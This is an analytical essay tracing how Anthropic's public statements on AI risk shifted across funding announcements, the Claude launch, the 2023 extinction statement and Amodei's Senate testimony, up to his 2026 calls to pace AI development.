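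A critic thought that preparing for all three cases at once made little sense, because what helps in one can do harm in another. Training larger models is a reasonable way to learn about them if AI is fairly easy to make safe, but it may cause a disaster if dangerous abilities arrive suddenly and nobody can control them. The critic would have preferred Anthropic to stop scaling until it could explain how new abilities had appeared between GPT-3 and GPT-4. Anthropic answered that some problems can be studied only in large models, but that doesn't reduce the danger of training them if the pessimistic case is true.

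Andy Matuschak, whose notes on the company are public, found the essay "awfully unpersuasive" on risk. He thought that the founders, funders, employees and the company as a whole would all have enormous incentives to move faster, and that if Anthropic believed it would resist them, it needed to explain why. He also passed on a complaint that the company had said nothing about its misplaced trust in Bankman-Fried, and quoted someone who thought its plan amounted to "we are the good guys".

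The news that day illustrated his point. On 8 March Kate Clark (2023) reported in *OpenAI Rival Anthropic Raises Funding at $4.1 Billion Valuation* that the venture capital firm Spark Capital was leading a $300 million investment. Anthropic had made very little revenue, and The Information, which published her story, attributed the $4.1 billion valuation to venture capitalists' enthusiasm for generative AI since ChatGPT. An investor paying that price would expect a lot of growth, and Anthropic had just published thousands of words about its strategy without discussing the pressure such expectations would create.

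The timing also counts against the fundraising explanation. Anthropic must have been talking to Spark while it was writing or approving an essay about catastrophe, and it published the essay before the money arrived. It seems unlikely that the essay was meant to attract investors, since it includes a passage on when to halt AI development.

### Announcements in the old style

Six days after the essay, Anthropic launched Claude and returned to the language it had used in 2021. *Introducing Claude* (2023) described an assistant that could summarise, write, answer questions and code, with "a high degree of reliability and predictability". Anthropic offered a full version and a cheaper, faster one called Claude Instant. Partners including Notion, Quora and DuckDuckGo had been testing Claude, and several of them praised it. A legal software company reported that Claude was good at understanding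 contracts.

The announcement doesn't mention catastrophic risk, and it includes some hype. Anthropic called Claude "state-of-the-art" and offered it for "cutting-edge use cases at scale", a year after Amodei had said the company shouldn't stir up excitement about the latest advances. These phrases are standard in the software business, but a company that was still mainly worried about feeding a race could have left them out. One person on an effective altruist forum asked why Anthropic was deploying Claude, given that this would probably intensify the race, and thought the company should say so openly if the point was to fund safety research.

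SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic raises $450M to build powerful but trustworthy AI systems* (2023) dates Anthropic's announcement of the Spark round to 23 May, by which time the round had grown to $450 million. Anthropic wrote about "reliable AI services" and the longer documents that Claude could now read. A partner from Spark joined the board. The announcement also mentioned "the opportunities and risks of AI", whereas the word "risks" had previously appeared only in an investor's name, but it still did not mention catastrophe.

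Anthropic's May 2023 funding announcement left out its views on catastrophe, even though they were already in an essay on its website. The mild wording of the 2021 and 2022 announcements was therefore probably just how Anthropic wrote for investors and customers, and might have been the same whatever it was saying elsewhere. That could be deliberate tact or mere convention, since hardly any company describes disasters in a funding announcement. But in 2021 outsiders had almost no other evidence of Anthropic's views, whereas by 2023 they could also read the essay.

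### Extinction and the Senate

A week after the funding announcement, Dario and Daniela Amodei signed a one-sentence statement about the risk of extinction from AI, as did Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind. The statement, quoted in the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and compares the danger to pandemics and nuclear war.

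The organisers thought that experts found it hard to voice such fears. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* was meant to create common knowledge of how many people shared them. A fear that many people hold becomes common knowledge only when everyone knows that the others hold it too. Ten executives might each fear extinction but keep quiet because they expect the others to think them cranks. If all ten sign the same statement, nobody stands out, and no company looks more dangerous than its competitors.

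That may explain some of the change at Anthropic. In 2021 it would have been a tiny start-up making an alarming claim alone. In May 2023 it was one of several companies whose executives signed the statement, and the signatories included James Manyika, the Google executive who had praised its partnership with Google in February. Speaking alongside others was safer for a founder worried about his credibility or his investors, so the statement isn't evidence for one motive over the other.

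Some people suspected the opposite motive. The Los Angeles Times (2023) asked in a headline whether the warning was a marketing ploy. Talk of extinction may have attracted money by making AI sound powerful. But if silence in 2021 and alarm in 2023 both helped fundraising, then the fundraising explanation fits whatever Anthropic did. To be useful, it needs a reason why investors' tastes changed. ChatGPT is a plausible one, though nobody has produced evidence that the founders thought about it that way.

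On the morning of the Senate hearing, Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) introduced Amodei as the head of a company "known for being slow and careful" in deploying AI. Four months earlier, Anthropic had first explained why it had held Claude back.

In *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D*, Amodei (2023) divided the risks of AI by when they might arrive. Problems with bias, privacy and misinformation already existed. Within two or three years, people might use AI to cause large-scale destruction, especially with biology. Further off, autonomous systems might be hard to control and, at the extreme, might threaten humanity. He focused mostly on the dangers two or three years away and asked for mandatory safety tests before companies release new models. He said strict tests might substantially slow AI development and that this "may be a necessary outcome".

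Amodei's biology warning is the clearest case of the company speaking out because it had new evidence. The six-month study behind the warning must have begun around January. Yet in its March essay Anthropic mentioned deliberate misuse only briefly, mostly as a danger that would remain even if alignment proved easy. Matuschak had complained that the company seemed to ignore "bad people doing bad things". By July Anthropic had results, and Amodei put misuse at the centre of his testimony, as one would expect if the company really did prefer to wait for evidence.

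It doesn't explain what Amodei said about extinction, for which he had no comparable study. He told the senators that the long-term risks were "at least potentially real". In March 2022 he had told the Future of Life Institute that the argument for them was "at least potentially legitimate". His stated confidence had hardly changed in sixteen months, but he was now willing to raise these risks in Congress, where Jack Clark had left them out in September 2022. This hearing had a different subject, how to regulate AI, which supports the idea that Anthropic mostly answered the questions people asked. Still, Amodei could choose which risks to write about, and he included the one that he admitted might sound like science fiction.

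Amodei's argument for acting early would also have worked in 2021. He told the senators that AI was becoming more powerful through three trends that multiply together: developers were using two to five times as many chips each year, chips were doubling in speed every one to two years, and algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. By this rough measure, AI would become about 6 to 20 times more powerful in one year and 30 to 400 times more powerful in two. He argued that Congress therefore had to make policy for models that didn't exist yet. He also said he had helped document this trend in 2018, three years before he founded Anthropic.

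He then explained why he was building something he considered so dangerous. One of his reasons was that a company at the frontier can "see ahead and warn about risks, as I'm doing today". That is a reasonable defence of Anthropic in July 2023, but it is harder to apply to the two years before.

### Amodei in 2026

By 2026 Amodei was regularly warning people about AI. In a January essay, quoted by SiliconANGLE (2026), he still disliked "doomerism" but thought the world was "considerably closer to real danger" than in 2023. When one of Anthropic's directors suggested a charm offensive about the benefits of AI, he refused, and a person present told The Information that he said "The stakes here are more existential." During that summer's World Cup, Anthropic ran a television advertisement that showed a row of tombstones. In September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies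 must slow the rate at which they improve their models. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports his warning that misaligned AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within six to twelve months. Anthropic was then preparing to sell shares to the public, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, pointed out that Amodei was calling for a slower race while running the company that was winning it. Amodei also wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that Anthropic had "always" put a substantial part of its efforts into studying and addressing the risks and informing the public about them. Its record from 2021 and 2022 supports the claim about studying the risks, but it told the public very little about them in those years.
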